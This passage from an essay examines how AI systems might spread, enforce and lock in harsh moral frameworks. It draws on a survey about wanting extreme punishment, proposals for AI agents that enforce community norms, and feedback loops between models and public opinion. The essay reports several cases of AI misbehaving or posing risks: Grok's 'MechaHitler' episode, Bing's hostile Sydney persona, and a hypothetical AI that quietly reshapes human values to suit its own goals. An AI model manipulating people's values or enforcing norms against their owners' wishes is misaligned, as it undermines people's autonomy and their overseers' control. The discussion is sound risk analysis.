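History is better evidence that ideologies can motivate atrocities than that neighbours would commit them unprompted. Armies, police and camp guards did most of the killing. The Red Guards acted without direct orders, but with the leadership's encouragement.

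An AI-supplied framework might also look nothing like fanaticism. Another reader of the essay argued that the greater danger often comes from ideas that people regard as neutral common sense. The reader's example was the killing of at least half a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments supported in the name of freedom. The reply was that this support came from fanatical anti-communism and violated liberal principles. That may be right, but the label won't give people much warning if they can recognise a respectable view as fanatical only after the killing. A chatbot could calmly present the ban on hiring former fraudsters as prudence and support it with statistics.

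### How many people want extreme punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries on whether people would welcome extreme punishment. The analysis covered the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. A person had to meet three conditions to count as "consistent and concerning".

1. Agree that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
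2. Choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain.
3. Say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who scored higher on sadism or on several measures of fanaticism were somewhat more likely to want hell created (correlations of 0.25 to 0.37).

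According to the essay, respondents may have clicked through without much thought, the samples don't represent whole populations, and questions may have changed meaning in translation. Many people also contradicted themselves, and only about a third of those surveyed remained in the analysis. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people hold these views, let alone how many would act on them. But they do suggest that a harsh framework would start with some support.

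AI could make harsh frameworks more common by speeding up the search for ideas that spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems could test and refine political stories and absolutist moral views much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones. But developers can also build models that calm users. GPT-5.2 resisted instructions to promote conspiracy theories, and a model that gives accurate answers will sometimes disappoint users who want an enemy to blame.

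The essay therefore proposes that developers train models on written principles that favour reason and compassion, and test them for fanatical traits. It argues that removing fanatical texts from the training data is unlikely to work. Doing so could also leave a model unable to explain what is wrong with those texts, and give developers an excuse to censor whatever they disliked. The proposed tests might have caught the version of xAI's Grok that called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, but they would be less likely to catch a mistake that the testers shared.

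Someone also has to choose the principles. Caplan worries that fear of global catastrophes will lead governments to accept surveillance that a totalitarian movement could later take over. An international body with the power to approve every model's values would pose a similar danger, because whoever captured it could impose one set of values everywhere.

### Whether people would go on enforcing it

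Most people who disapprove of a stranger's behaviour say nothing, and the effect of a persuasive conversation with a chatbot fades within months. Large-scale enforcement would therefore require constant reminders, penalties that take little effort to impose, or AI agents that report offences by default. Developers could prevent default reporting by having agents report an offence only when their owner asks, which would leave the owner to decide each time whether it was worth pursuing.

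People also lose more by enforcing a harsh norm as it condemns more of their neighbors. In a town of 1,000 with ten outcasts, everyone else gives up 1% of their possible workers, customers and friends. With 300 outcasts, they give up 30%, and there are enough outcasts to employ and marry one another.

Movements can reach that point through what *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls purity spirals, in which members prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures and the definition of an enemy keeps expanding. If a movement expelled 5% of its remaining members each year, more than half would be gone after 14 years. The essay's examples are the Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution, neither of which lasted long at full intensity.

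AI could weaken this limit. If AI systems did the outcasts' jobs, the town would lose much less by excluding them. This is a local version of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a harmful ideology no longer depends on the people it harms. The limit would still apply to friendship and marriage, unless people came to prefer AI companions.

Hadfield proposes making AI agents part of norm enforcement, provided that democratic institutions set the norms. People keep their promises partly because others will refuse to deal with them if they don't. If agents that ignore broken promises replace human business partners, this pressure disappears. She and her co-author therefore want agents to learn what a community punishes and help punish it. An agent that buys supplies for a shop might refuse to buy from a firm that ignores court judgments, but still buy from one whose owner supported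 the losing candidate.

The agents would settle doubtful cases by consulting new institutions in which citizens' panels or juries write and update the standards. Democratic procedures would determine who sits on these panels and juries, so AI companies couldn't choose the members. An agent could send such a case to a jury, or to a model that predicts what the jury would decide.

However, the same agents could sustain a bad norm just as well. Hadfield and her co-author measure an agent's compliance by how often it does things the community classifies as punishable. In a village where everyone has to burn a tenth of their grain, an agent with a perfect record would burn its owner's share and join the boycott of anyone who didn't.

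They partly answer this by requiring that citizens can change the institutions, and by asking agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an ordinary failure to comply. This could work while critics feel free to speak. If fear had already silenced them, the panels would hear mostly from supporters, and the agents would lack the reluctance that now stops many people from punishing their neighbours. The Turkana disapprove of punishment beyond a fixed limit, and an agent that refused to exceed such a limit would at least reduce the damage.

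### Whether objecting could become too costly

The rule that anyone who hires a former fraudster shares his guilt could keep the ban going after most people had stopped believing in it. But Kuran argued that unpopular governments can collapse without warning, and such an order might too. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could help resistance movements share information. AI agents that keep enforcing by default would work against these movements, because a person can quietly change her mind and forget to change her agent's settings.

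The company behind a popular chatbot might be the first to learn about hidden opposition, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a neighbour. If it published anonymous totals, it could show a whole country how many people privately share a view, as researchers did for a few hundred men in Riyadh. If it kept quiet, or a government made it do so, each critic would go on thinking he was almost alone. Users would stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Surveys run by people with no stake in the answer would be safer.

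Dissent also becomes easier when fewer people can take away a critic's livelihood. Broader protection against being fired for lawful speech, which most private employees lacked after Charlie Kirk's death, would make it harder to ruin a critic financially while leaving people free to avoid her socially.

The collapse of such an order might not bring freedom. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions, and that people seek certainty when institutions collapse. If the order had taught millions of people to punish others on a model's advice, they would keep those habits, and the next movement could use them.

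### Whether the framework would stop changing

Feedback between AI models and their users could contribute to lock-in, a state in which people can hardly change their values or institutions any more. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material became part of the text on which companies train later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

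Nobody was punishing people who disagreed with Sydney, but if people were afraid to disagree, the feedback would also distort what models learned about public opinion. Suppose 40% of people privately oppose banning a former fraudster from working, but only 10% dare to say so. A model trained on what people write in public will learn that 90% support the ban, and its answers to users will repeat that figure. Some of the remaining critics then stop objecting publicly, and the next model is trained on text in which only 5% object.

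Developers could break this cycle by checking their models against anonymous surveys and by keeping older texts in the training data. They might not want to if describing the hidden opposition accurately would offend their most vocal users.

A community could also deliberately keep a framework from changing. Scriptures hardly change, but the people who interpret them change their minds, quarrel and die. If a community always used the same AI model to interpret its framework and never updated the model, the interpretation could stay fixed too. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator might use error correction to keep an AI system's goals constant after his death. Believers without a dictator could do the same with a model they trusted.

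An old model would lack information about recent events and medicines, which would give its users a reason to switch. They could instead use a new model for practical questions and keep the old one for moral ones. Fanatical governments have done something similar by letting scientists follow the evidence in weapons research while enforcing doctrine elsewhere. But moral questions change too. If a new kind of work emerged after the old model was trained, people couldn't easily use the model to judge who was cheating at it, and rival interpreters would offer their own answers.

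If rules expired unless people renewed them, a framework would be less likely to become permanent through neglect. Citizens' panels of the kind Hadfield proposes could review each norm every few years, publish the arguments against it, and hear from people it has harmed. The reviews would help only if they were more than a formality, and frightened panel members would tend to renew everything.

A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* described a case these safeguards might miss, in which an AI system that has to respect human values gradually changes those values until they suit its own goals. If people's private opinions had changed too, an anonymous survey would find no hidden opposition, and a panel free to abolish the norm would vote to keep it. Criticism would then have to come from people who had grown up under other norms. Leaving some communities outside the shared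 framework would ensure that such people still existed, though some of those communities might enforce worse norms.
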